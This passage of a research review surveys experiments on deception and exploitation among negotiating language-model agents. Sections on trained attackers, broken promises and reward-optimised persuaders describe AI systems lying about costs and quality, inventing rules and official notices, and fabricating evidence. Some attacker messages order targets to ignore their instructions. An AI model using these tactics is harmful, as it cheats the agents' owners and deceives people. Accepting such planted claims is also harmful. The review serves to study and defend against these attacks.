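The agents were also less trusting when neither side knew the other's limit than when only one side lacked that information. When neither knew, the judge model scored their credulity between 1.4 and 2.1 out of 4. Some agents still lied outright in these trials. One seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 named a minimum price about a dollar above its real one, for goods that cost only a few dollars.

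All five models earned close to half the surplus on average, although some were less honest than others. This doesn't show that lying is useless, because each model played against itself and so lost in one role whatever it gained by lying in the other.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own share of the surplus. They trained either the seller or the buyer against an unmodified copy of the model, using two training methods. On a scale where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's, training the seller raised the average price by 0.35 with one method and 0.47 with the other, while training the buyer lowered it by about 0.45. The trained agents' honesty also fell by up to 0.72 points on the four-point scale.

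With the more effective method, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average even though they could have refused to buy. This is exploitation in the strict sense. The buyer was an ordinary model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

The buyer seems to have overpaid mainly because the seller made greedy offers and the buyer failed to check them against its own instructions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that the messages stayed bland while the offers moved past the other side's limit. Lies about the seller's costs can't fully explain the overpayment, because the buyer knew its own limit and no fact about the seller could make it worth paying more.

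Training buyer and seller at the same time did not teach them to resist each other. The two roles shared one set of parameters, and each was rewarded for its own profit. Prices moved in the seller's favour, fewer deals closed, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available surplus. Buyers also became slightly more credulous, so rewarding an agent for profit does not by itself make it suspicious.

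### Which models break their promises?

A false promise works only if the speaker is willing to break it and the listener is willing to believe it. Most experiments measure only one of these traits.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how often speakers go back on what they announce. They put nine models through six one-shot games for three to five players. In each scenario, they told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked for its actual move. The models went back on their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and the rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

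Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, a player who volunteers for a chore gets nothing, everyone else gets $1, and each player loses $5 if nobody volunteers. If two players have said they will volunteer, one of them can back out and gain $1 at no cost to the others. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would hurt the group.

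Broken promises in the public goods game are the harmful kind. Each player starts with five tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, each token contributed gives half a token to every player, including the contributor. Contributing therefore benefits the group at the contributor's expense, so a selfish player would promise five tokens and contribute none. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of these scenarios, the rate expected from a player that always contributes nothing, since one in six promises was already to contribute zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its promise in 42% of them and Qwen3-30B in none.

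These rates are probably higher because the models hadn't chosen the announcements and were instructed to maximise their own payout, with no mention of a duty to keep their word. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break one of its own, but that remains a guess. In most of the reasoning they examined, the models showed little or no sign of noticing that they were breaking a promise. An agent may therefore break a promise without planning to deceive, and a safeguard that looks for such a plan in its reasoning would miss these cases.

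The model could break these promises whether or not anyone believed them. The study therefore shows that a cooperative agent should be careful about trusting other agents' commitments, but it does not establish whether agents do trust them.

### How long do buyers believe a lying seller?

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, measured how buyers responded to automated sellers that followed fixed rules. They entered the sellers in GLEE, a competition where agents play economic games against a shared pool of other agents and people. Some of the buyers may not have been language models, which is a limitation of the study.

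Each game had 20 rounds. In every round the seller knew whether a unit was good or bad, but the buyer saw only whether the seller recommended it. The sellers recommended every good unit and a fraction q of the bad ones. Galat and Rizoiu randomly set q to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for each game.

Believing such a seller can still be sensible. Let p be the share of good units, v the value of a good unit and c the price, and suppose a bad unit is worth nothing. A buyer who follows every recommendation comes out ahead, or at least breaks even, as long as

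q ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × (v / c − 1).

Suppose half the units are good and every unit costs $100. If a good unit is worth $250, the right-hand side is 1.5, and a buyer can profit by following even a seller who recommends everything, because the average unit is worth $125. If a good unit is worth $150, the right-hand side is 0.5, and a buyer who follows every recommendation loses money on average when the seller recommends more than half of the bad units.

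The buyers roughly followed this logic. Where believing every recommendation still benefited buyers, sellers who recommended every unit made a sale in 80.7% of rounds, compared with 61.3% for honest sellers. Where it didn't, recommending every unit lowered the sale rate by 6.7 percentage points. These results are strong because Galat and Rizoiu set their analysis in advance and the main comparisons drew on more than 6,000 randomly assigned games.

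Buyers in the first group did better on average by buying than by refusing, so the extra sales are not exploitation in the strict sense. The lies still cost buyers money. In the $250 example, a buyer that follows every recommendation would average $75 profit a round with an honest seller ($150 in half the rounds), but only $25 with a seller who recommends everything.

Lying also worked less well over time. Across all the games, sellers who recommended everything made a sale in 78% of first rounds, but by the sixth round this had fallen to 46%, the same rate as an honest seller's. These buyers could learn because they found out the quality of what they bought.

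In some games, Galat and Rizoiu also varied the wording. A bare "Yes" or "No" sold as many units as a standard sales message, and more rhetorical wording sold 4.4 percentage points fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The false claim itself persuaded the buyers, and more elaborate wording had no measurable added effect. This part of the study was exploratory and had too few games to rule out an effect of a few points.

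### One greedy party in a cooperative group

A greedy agent in a group has to win over several others. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six GPT-4 agents negotiate several issues in a building project, such as its location and the compensation for neighbouring cities. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total that it would accept. The agent proposing the project made the final offer, which passed if it met the minimums of at least five agents, including the proposer and the agent funding the project.

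The experimenters prompted most agents to compromise, rather than training them to. They told these agents to accommodate the others and to treat any deal above their minimum as better than none. They then told one or more agents to be greedy, or told one to sabotage the talks.

| Who was not cooperating | Share of negotiations that reached a deal |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% |
| One greedy party, not the proposer | 57% |
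| The proposer was greedy | 27% |
| Two greedy parties, neither the proposer | 65% |
| One saboteur, free to choose a victim | 63% |
| One saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

With 20 negotiations in each condition, the drop from 81% to 57% could well be due to chance, but the drop to 27% almost certainly isn't. A greedy proposer can cause that damage without persuading anyone, because it makes the final offer itself, and the others are left with their minimum scores when that offer fails.

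The final deals are better evidence that messages influenced other agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that when another party was greedy, the compromising proposer's offers could give that party more at the expense of the others, or even of the proposer. A saboteur with an assigned victim also lowered that victim's score in the final deal, especially when the saboteur sided with the proposer and the funder. Saboteurs without an assigned victim had less influence, and the other agents often ignored them and followed the majority.

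García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, cast doubt on whether the game tests persuasion. They had the proposer write its final offer without hearing from the other agents. With GPT-4o Mini, the proposer still reached an acceptable deal in 80% or 90% of runs, depending on how long it could think, compared with 80% when all six agents talked. The game's description names the parties and explains the disputes, so a proposer can guess what an environmental group wants without asking it.

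The other parties don't vote. The software accepts an offer on their behalf whenever it meets their minimum, so messages can't persuade them to accept a worse one. Messages can influence only the proposer, and García and colleagues found that it made little use of what the others said. In their runs, the final scores were most unequal with a greedy agent, while a saboteur hardly changed the scores.

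The reproduction used smaller models and only ten runs per condition, so the original GPT-4 proposer may have been easier to persuade. A greedy party could gain by persuading the proposer, but usually at another party's expense, because 62 of the 77 deals that would pass could not be improved for one party without making another worse off.

### Rapport and flattery

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of friendliness. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each talk to a copy of itself. First they recorded the model's answer to a contested question, such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere or which of two politicians had done more good. Then the copy wrote a message arguing for a different answer.

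The experimenters used the same message, word for word, in every condition and changed only what came before it. In some conditions, the two copies first had a short friendly chat about something else, or the model read a scripted one. In others, the model's instructions said it already had a trusting relationship with the copy. Any difference between conditions therefore had to come from the relationship.

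Without any trust-building, GPT-4o changed its answer to 36% of the contested factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 to 60% and Gemini 2.0 to 78%. Every trust-building method raised the rate significantly overall. Whether the chat was funny or sympathetic made little difference. The comparison condition had no earlier conversation, so a dull chat of the same length might have had some of the same effect. But instructions describing a trusted partner also raised the rate without any chat, which suggests that trust itself contributed.

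Trust had much less effect on how much money the models invested. Buyl and colleagues also had the models play investment games, in which a player decides how much of a budget to give a partner, who receives a multiple of it and may return some. Trust-building increased investments mainly for Gemini 2.0. GPT-4o hardly changed, perhaps because it already invested 79% of a small budget, and DeepSeek-V3 invested significantly less when the budgets were large. Across the different ways of building trust, success at changing opinions had little correlation, or even a strong negative one, with success at attracting investment, so an agent that is easily persuaded to change its opinion may still be careful with its money.

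None of these experiments shows how much an agent will concede when it is told that it is fair or generous. The friendly chats also didn't attach praise to a request, so they weren't flattery in the usual sense. The happy buyers studied by Luca and colleagues didn't test flattery either, because a cheerful tone need not include a compliment.

Flattery is the least tested of the common tactics where money or points are at stake. The evidence is strongest for false claims about quality, although their effect depends on whether the agent can still gain by believing them. Begging clearly succeeded once against an old model, and later work on emotions suggests that its effect varies from model to model. There is good evidence that models break promises of future benefits, but little that other agents make concessions in return for them. Invented rules have appeared mostly in messages from opponents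 trained to win, such as the one that misstated which hand beats which in Trust-and-Split.

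## What do opponents say when they are trained to profit?

When a scripted tactic such as begging fails, the experimenter learns only that one wording failed against one model. An opponent who wanted the money would try something else. Testing a fixed list of tactics therefore gives only a lower bound on how far an opponent can push an agent, and that bound becomes less accurate as developers train their models to resist the listed tactics.

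Several groups have instead let the opponent learn what to write by scoring it on the money, points or agreement it gets.

### A search for profitable instructions

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play as the attacker against six target models in four games. Each game lasted at most ten turns, and players could send a message with each move. Both sides had plain instructions to maximise their own payoff. The targets were ordinary assistants that nobody had trained or prompted to cooperate.

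- Ultimatum bargaining is the split of 100 described earlier, in which each player has a private cost of 30.
- In bilateral trade, the attacker rents a computer chip for a day. The rental is worth 80 to the attacker and costs the seller 40.
- In the provision-point game, each player gains 70 if their contributions add up to at least 100. Otherwise both get their money back.
- In the first-price auction, each player values an item at 30 and submits one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.

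The search changed only the attacker's instructions, not its parameters. Each round produced three variants of every set of instructions in a small pool, played several games with each variant, and kept the four that earned the most. After five rounds, the search had tried at most about 60 sets of instructions against a given target. Profit was the only feedback, and no judge read the messages. Wang and colleagues then played 20 new games with the winning instructions and 20 with the original ones. The new games matter because the best of 60 candidates was usually somewhat lucky in the games used to select it.

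The table shows the attacker's average surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Ultimatum | Trade | Provision-point | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70.0 | 12.2 → 29.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.0 → 45.5 | 14.49 → 20.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 17.25 → 39.0 | 6.8 → 24.05 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16.0 → 37.75 | 9.15 → 27.6 |
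| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 19.75 → 30.0 | 4.45 → 27.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.3 | 7.62 → 16.8 |

In the first three games, a deal creates a joint surplus of at most 40, so an attacker surplus above 40 means the target would have done better to refuse. Twelve of the 18 average attacker surpluses for these games ended up above 40.

GPT-OSS-120B did worst. In ultimatum bargaining, it let the attacker have 95 of the 100 in all 20 games, losing 25 each time. In the provision-point game, it paid the whole 100 every time for a benefit worth 70. In the trade game, it rented out the chip for about 20 on average, half what the rental cost it.

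GPT-5.2's average surplus in ultimatum bargaining was −13.1, although it looks safe because its opponent's average was 39.1, just below 40. Every deal creates 40 and every refusal creates nothing. The two averages add up to 26, so GPT-5.2 apparently accepted deals in 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 in each. Averaging over all games can hide such bad deals when the target sometimes refuses. For the other five targets, the two averages add up to exactly 40, so they never refused.

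The line at 40 doesn't apply to the auction, because a losing bidder there ends with zero. But an attacker surplus of 29.15 means the attacker won an item worth 30 for less than 1. GPT-OSS-120B could probably have won with a bid of 5. Kimi-K2 was among the harder targets in the other games but did almost as badly here, so a model's resistance in one kind of deal is weak evidence that it will resist in another.

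Wang and colleagues don't report a run in which the attacker made the same offers without sending messages, so the figures don't separate the effect of the messages from that of the greedy moves. The messages probably account for most of the effect in ultimatum bargaining, because a model told to maximise its own payoff has no ordinary reason to accept 5 against a cost of 30.

Even opponents that haven't been trained to profit can take most of the available surplus. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), buying agents based on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models accepted deals that gave them almost none of the surplus when they haggled with an ordinary Gemini 3 Flash seller. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared models' play with the game-theoretic equilibrium in auctions, markets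 and public goods games. The models conceded more than the equilibrium predicts, and they yielded to pressure and to extreme opening offers. This is a looser standard than exploitation, since an agent that concedes too much may still gain from the deal. The attackers that Wang and colleagues optimised got their targets to accept deals that were worse for them than no deal.

### What the attackers wrote

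Wang and colleagues sorted the attackers' messages into 21 groups by similarity and had a model label them. About half of the groups relied on an invented rule or a false official notice. In the auction, the attacker posed as a test supervisor and announced that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid. In the trade game, it claimed there was an official price band of 18 to 30 and warned that a higher price could lead to an audit, though the seller's cost was 40.

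In other messages, the attacker described nonexistent technical faults. It told one target that the display had swapped the two players' shares, so that an offer of 5 was really an offer of 95. In another message, it claimed that the system reliably recorded only the first contribution, so the target should go first and pay nearly everything. The attacker also told more familiar bargaining lies. It mentioned a rival offer about to expire, claimed a strict spending limit of 20 and later raised it to 40, or suggested that both players bid around 15 and then bid 20 itself.

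These are invented norms, like the school discount in the lathe sale, and they explain how a self-interested target can accept a deal that benefits its opponent at its own expense. A guilt appeal needs a listener that cares about the other side, whereas a false rule makes accepting look profitable by changing what the listener believes its options are worth. Even an agent with no cooperative leanings can fall for a false rule, so the losses are weak evidence of whether cooperativeness makes an agent easier to exploit.

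None of the 21 groups relied on flattery or guilt. This is weak evidence that such appeals are less effective, because the search covered only a few dozen sets of instructions, and targets told to maximise their own payoff have little reason to respond to guilt. The grouping was also crude because it used word frequencies reduced to two dimensions. Some groups contained ordinary bargaining, including one in which the attacker proposed an even split and called it fair.

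Many of the messages overlap with prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in text that a model should treat only as information. Wang and colleagues write that the attackers did not rely mainly on prompt injection, and that much of their text would look harmless to a conventional security check. Yet messages in several groups ordered the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which is prompt injection by any usual definition. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the attackers earned from each group of messages, so it's unclear how much of the targets' loss came from these commands and how much from lies told while bargaining. The two need different defences, because a developer can train a model never to take orders from its opponent, but a model that bargains has to give some weight to its opponent's claims.

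### A learned lie in Trust-and-Split

A search over instructions can only bring out what the attacking model can already write, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, into a successful attacker. They trained it on its own payoff in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game with private hands of rock, paper or scissors. Its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary assistant model roughly 17 times its size, whose parameters stayed fixed during training.

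Averaged over three training runs, the small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to gain at the expense of GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept widening. Piche and colleagues found that the small model sometimes reversed the rules of rock, paper, scissors. When it held scissors against rock, it would write that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer of them. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the published exchange, its reasoning works through the arithmetic and never mentions that its opponent might be lying.

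This lie is also an invented norm, and it was unusually easy to check. GPT-OSS-120B had the contents of both hands and needed only the rules of a children's game to detect the lie. Its reasoning effort was set to low, so the result may be better evidence about models that reason briefly than about what GPT-OSS-120B can work out with more reasoning.

Piche and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano as the fixed opponent. The attacker needed about 150 steps before it began to profit, and it found the same lie. They did only one run because access to GPT-5 nano was slow and expensive, so the result shows that the attack can work on a second model but not how reliably. The run took about 56 hours on one H100 processor and cost $300 in fees, which is little for an attacker with real money at stake.

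Here too, the effect of the messages is hard to separate from the effect of the greedy claims. The trained agent lied only some of the time and also claimed coins for itself, and the published rewards don't show how much the lies added. The comparison with self-play is more informative, because the greedy agents that trained against copies of themselves stayed honest about their hands.

### Dishonesty that nobody asked for

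Models lie even without being trained to. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4 without special preparation. Grok 4 still achieved competitive results, so bargaining well did not require frequent lying. The grocery sellers tested by Miceli-Barone and colleagues also misled their buyers, but they gained nothing from it until reinforcement learning made them better bargainers. Feedback on profit lets an opponent keep the lies that increase it and drop the others.

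*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening after a single round of feedback. Pairs of bidders competed for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a client played by GPT-4o chose the winner from their statements, without seeing what either could do. When each bidder submitted one proposal and the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models tested made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. Explicit permission to deceive increased the density of their lies but hardly changed how often they won.

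Ying and colleagues then let each model review a finished session and rewrite its own instructions, with no change to its parameters. In the setting that allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and the number of false claims also rose. Some of the higher win rate may have come from models learning honest ways to write better proposals. The client is harmed by getting a worse contractor, but the study doesn't convert that loss into money.

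Telling a model to be honest may not stop it from becoming deceptive when it is trained to profit. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and the models became more deceptive even when they were instructed to stay truthful. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. A company could train a sales agent this way without intending to deceive anyone, and a buyer's agent would still face the false claims.

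### Persuaders rewarded for changing minds

In other experiments, the persuader is rewarded for changing the listener's belief, with no money involved. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a persuader's success rate from about 24% to over 93%, and the skill carried over to other models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that even a Llama model with three billion parameters became more persuasive with this kind of training.

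*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* shows what such persuaders learn to write, using historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and stated, after each of three messages, how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

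When the juror began at 10%, training raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for the other. The number of invented evidence claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The experimenters could count these far more reliably than in an open debate because the evidence list was fixed. The fabrication also spread to tasks outside the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

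Training against a more sceptical juror led to more lying. One prosecutor used false information in 73% of trials after training against a juror that initially put the chance of guilt at 50%, and in nearly all trials after training against one that started at 10%. If bargaining works the same way, making an agent harder to persuade could lead opponents trained against it to tell bolder lies.

The trained prosecutors also got worse at recognising claims they had invented. When asked whether false claims were accurate facts about the case, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions did. Some of the false evidence was therefore error rather than deliberate deceit, though it misleads the listener either way. In other runs, the prompt defined the forbidden strategies, and the prosecutors used them even though their reasoning showed that they knew which ones were forbidden.

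These results measure changes in belief, and agents may be harder to persuade when money is at stake. A model playing a juror loses nothing by changing its mind, whereas a seller that accepts a false claim loses money. Buyl and colleagues found little connection between the trust-building that changed models' opinions and the trust-building that attracted their investments, so a 93% success rate at changing beliefs doesn't imply a 93% chance of winning a concession.

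### Odd stories about coffee beans

Training opponents to profit is one way to find tactics that aren't on a fixed list. Another is to generate so many tactics that they include some a tester would not think of. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from negotiation to Soviet history and turn each into about a dozen bargaining strategies, roughly 30,000 in all. They gave these strategies to a GPT-5 buyer with $30 to spend. The seller, an ordinary assistant model, had ten coffee beans. It valued each bean at $4, and the buyer valued each at $8.

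In some of the strategies, the buyer invented a treaty that capped the price of coffee at $2 a bean. In others, it claimed that a random number generator had set its price, or that a mathematical limit in its payment software prevented it from going above $3. When GPT-5 played both sides in 1,000 negotiations without such a strategy, the seller never took a loss. Against the generated strategies, GPT-5 sold below $4 in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

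Huang and colleagues think the odd stories worked because safety training covers tricks that work on people, and these stories would not. They report that the models resisted familiar tactics, including appeals to authority. But they give no loss rate for these tactics, and their baseline is a buyer with no strategy. Many of the strategies also came with very low offers, so a buyer that bid just as low in plain language might have caused some of the same losses.

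The results from Wang and colleagues also count against that explanation. Their most profitable attackers appealed to authority by posing as auditors and test supervisors, and they got concessions from every model they faced. Perhaps the wording matters more than the type of tactic. A claim of authority may work when it is tailored to the game and the target, including the number most likely to persuade it, even if a stock claim fails. If so, passing a test on "authority appeals" shows only that an agent resists the examples in that test.

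### Many tries against a target that never learns

Even at a loss rate of 0.5%, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If it draws 200 of the generated strategies and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Huang and colleagues did not select their strategies for profit, but an attacker would keep the ones that had worked.

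*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) lets the attacker remember every attempt and revise the next one, while the target starts each conversation with no memory of the last. The targets in the profit experiments also had no memory of earlier games. Attackers outside the laboratory could often get the same advantage by renting access to the target's underlying model and practising in private. But an agent's owner could also keep records across conversations and notice if the agent kept receiving strange stories about coffee. None of these experiments gave the target that kind of help.

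Wang and colleagues also ran a separate search for each target, and they don't report whether an attacker tuned to one model can exploit another. If it can't, an agent whose model and instructions are secret would be safer than the table suggests. Bozdag and colleagues did find transfer, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy would help, though their finding concerned beliefs.

Short games also favour the attacker, because a target that met the same opponent again could use its memory of the first bad deal. In Galat and Rizoiu's 20-round sales, sellers who recommended every unit had lost their advantage by the sixth round. But memory helps only if the agent acts on it. GPT-OSS-120B was exploited in Trust-and-Split even though the game lasts ten rounds and reveals both hands after each one.

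All the targets in these profit experiments were ordinary assistants, and no published search seems to have targeted a model trained on joint welfare. Such a search might find very little deception. Training on the sum of rewards doesn't teach an agent to resist a plain transfer, so an attacker looking only for profit might learn that it can get one by asking.

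## Does the outcome depend on who persuades or on who is persuaded?

In the ultimatum games run by Wang and colleagues, the optimised attacker averaged a surplus of 65 against GPT-OSS-120B and 39 against GPT-5.2, so the outcome depended on the target as well as the attack. Anyone protecting an agent needs to know which matters more to decide whether to focus on filtering incoming messages or on choosing and training the agent.

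Sadab and colleagues measured this with a tournament of 1,049 negotiations among fifteen agents. They used the money game described earlier, in which a requester asks for money for people in need and a holder has instructions to keep as much of its $100 as it can. Each side could send up to ten messages, and a judge model recorded every explicit dollar commitment.

Thirteen of the agents were ordinary models, and the experimenters had fine-tuned the other two to persuade. None had a cooperative reward. The requester could only write, so all the money it got came from what it wrote.

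### Splitting the variance between the two sides

If a holder gives away $60 in a single game, we can't tell whether the requester was persuasive or the holder was easily persuaded. A round robin can separate the two because every agent meets every other in both roles. Suppose two requesters each face two holders. The first holder gives them $10 and $14, and the second gives them $60 and $64. Changing the holder moves the average gift from $12 to $62, while changing the requester moves it only from $35 to $39. The holder accounts for more than 99% of the variance among the four gifts.

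The tournament applies the same reasoning to repeated games. The share that changes hands when requester i meets holder j is

y = μ + rᵢ + hⱼ + mᵢⱼ + e,

where μ is the overall average, rᵢ and hⱼ are the general tendencies of the two agents, mᵢⱼ is any special effect of that pairing, and e is the chance variation between games with the same pairing. Each pairing played four or six games, which allowed Sadab and colleagues to separate m from e.

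The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in outcomes, the requester's identity 2%, and the specific pairing of the two 3%. Nearly all the rest was chance variation, so one test game is weak evidence about an agent. On average, individual holders lost between 0% and 83.5% of the $100, while individual requesters took between 15% and 32%, excluding one whose software failed in half its games.

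A few extreme agents could produce much of this gap. Three holders never lost a game and gave away almost nothing, while the two fine-tuned agents gave away a lot, so the experimenters repeated the calculation without these agents.

| Agents included | Games | Holder's share of variance | Requester's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Without the three never-losing holders | 839 | 41.4% | 3.1% |
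| Without the two fine-tuned agents | 779 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22.3% | 4.3% |

In the last row, the holder still explains about five times as much as the requester, but the 95% interval for that ratio is 1.4 to 8.9. Among typical models, the two shares may be much closer than 47% and 2%.

The 2% measures how much the requesters differed from one another in their effect, not how much their appeals increased giving. If all fifteen requesters had written equally persuasive appeals, the requester's identity would have explained none of the variance, even if no holder would have given anything without being asked. The requesters seem to have been rather alike. They privately labelled 36% of their messages as relying on gratitude and rapport, 17% on emotional appeal, and fewer than 1% on logical argument.

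### Pleading for one person or for many

Sadab and colleagues varied the messages further by having requesters plead for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half. The contrast comes from research on charity, where some studies found that people give more to an identified individual.

The instruction did change what the requesters wrote. They named a protagonist in 80% of messages when pleading for one person and in 44% when pleading for a group. But they raised 19.8% of the money for individuals and 22.0% for groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

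Because the experiment might have been too small to distinguish a real effect from chance, the experimenters ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. The test ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction (about $6.50 a game), but not one of 0.15 (about $5). Any advantage from pleading for one person was probably no more than about $1.10.

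This is good evidence that a requester gains little from these holders by swapping one sympathetic story for another. It is weaker evidence about messages in general, because both versions asked for a gift out of sympathy. Neither tried to change what the holder believed about the rules or its own payoff, which the most profitable attacks did try to do.

The games also provide weak evidence about whether flattery works when money is at stake, a question on which there is little other evidence. Messages that expressed thanks or appreciation were associated with larger transfers, even after the experimenters controlled for which two agents were playing. But requesters also thank holders who have just given them money, so the transfers may have prompted the thanks.

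### What the first reply predicts

The holder gave nothing in 47% of games, everything in 11%, and more than half but not all of the money in only 3%. If requesters had gradually worn holders down, more games should have ended in that last range.

Sadab and colleagues found that a holder's first reply was a good guide to its losses. They counted a reply as a refusal if it conceded nothing, so a holder could refuse by saying no or by asking a question. Although all the holders had the same instructions, their rates of refusing on the first turn ranged from 27% to 100%. Those that refused more often lost less over all their games, with a rank correlation of −0.73. (A value of −1 would mean that ranking the holders by refusal exactly reversed their ranking by loss.)

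Some of that correlation is built in, because money given on the first turn counts towards the total. When the experimenters measured refusals in one half of each holder's games and losses in the other half, the correlation was −0.75. Splitting the games rules out luck shared by the two measurements, but it doesn't remove the built-in part, because a holder that tends to give early will do so in both halves. First replies are still useful for choosing between models. Twenty per model ranked the holders almost as well as the whole tournament did, and they cost far less to collect.

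The size of the first concession mattered too. Holders lost everything in 4% of games when their first gift was $5 or less, in 80% when it was between $25 and $50, and in 95% when it was above $50. This is partly because a holder that has given $60 has only $40 left to lose. But that doesn't explain the whole pattern, because a holder that has given $30 still has most of its money. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused on only 27% of first turns, but its first gifts averaged $4.53, and it lost 10.8% overall.

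An agent that refuses at first can still give in later. Going by the published counts, holders refused the opening request in 651 games and gave in later in 159 of them, about a quarter. When they gave in later, they lost 41.6% on average, slightly more than the 38.5% lost by holders that conceded at once. Agents in other experiments have also refused at first and accepted a falsehood later.

When a holder's private reasoning identified a persuasion attempt, its odds of conceding on that turn were about a third lower. But Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 21.5% of its turns, more often than most holders, still gave away 30% of its money.

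### Training a holder to give or to refuse

Holders with identical instructions behaved so differently that Sadab and colleagues suspected training was the cause. They tested this by changing the training in both directions.

The first change was the fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B described earlier, which used persuasive dialogues about charity, health, finance and similar subjects that contained almost no refusals. It raised the share the model gave away as a holder from 12% to 84%. The model's chance of conceding something in its first reply rose from 14% to 71%, and its average gift in that reply rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

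The training hardly improved the model's ability to persuade. As a requester, the fine-tuned model took 19.8% of the holders' money. The original model's published average is 9.1%, but its software failed in half its games, so it must have taken about 18% in the other half. A company that trained a sales assistant this way could lose most of the model's resistance to persuasion while gaining very little persuasiveness.

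The missing refusals are a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The experimenters also removed hedging from the dialogues and added a short empathetic opening to most of the assistant's messages. These changes alone may have made the model agree to more requests. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained on similar dialogues that include refusals would help to settle this. The fine-tuned model also ran as a compressed local copy, while the original ran through an online service, but compression seems unlikely to explain so large a change.

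*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found a different side effect of such data. Fine-tuning on harmless persuasion examples made a model more likely to start persuading people unprompted, including on harmful topics. Standard safety tests might miss either change, because they often check whether a model complies with prohibited requests, and a request to give to charity isn't prohibited. It would be useful to repeat the holder test after training on cooperative bargaining dialogues, in which refusals may be just as rare.

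To make the opposite change, Sadab and colleagues distilled two holders that never lost, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, into Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained it on 842 replies, all from games in which the two Grok models had kept the full $100. They also trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a requester, using messages that had won money for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They then played the original and trained versions against each other. The table shows the share of the money that the holder gave away.

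| | Original holder | Distilled holder |
|---|---|---|
| Original requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Distilled requester | 99.0% | 2.1% |

Training the holder almost eliminated its losses, while training the requester made little difference against either holder. However, the comparison favoured the holder for two reasons. The original holder already gave away so much that a better requester could gain only 9.4 points more, and 16% of the distilled holder's training replies were refusals of requests from DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models the distilled requester had learned to imitate. Against other small holders, the same requester training raised takings from 43.6% to 68.0%.

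The distilled holder kept all its money in 98% of its games. But none of the games included a request it should have granted, such as an invoice for goods its owner had received, so the result doesn't show whether it would still grant legitimate requests.

### Are good persuaders hard to persuade?

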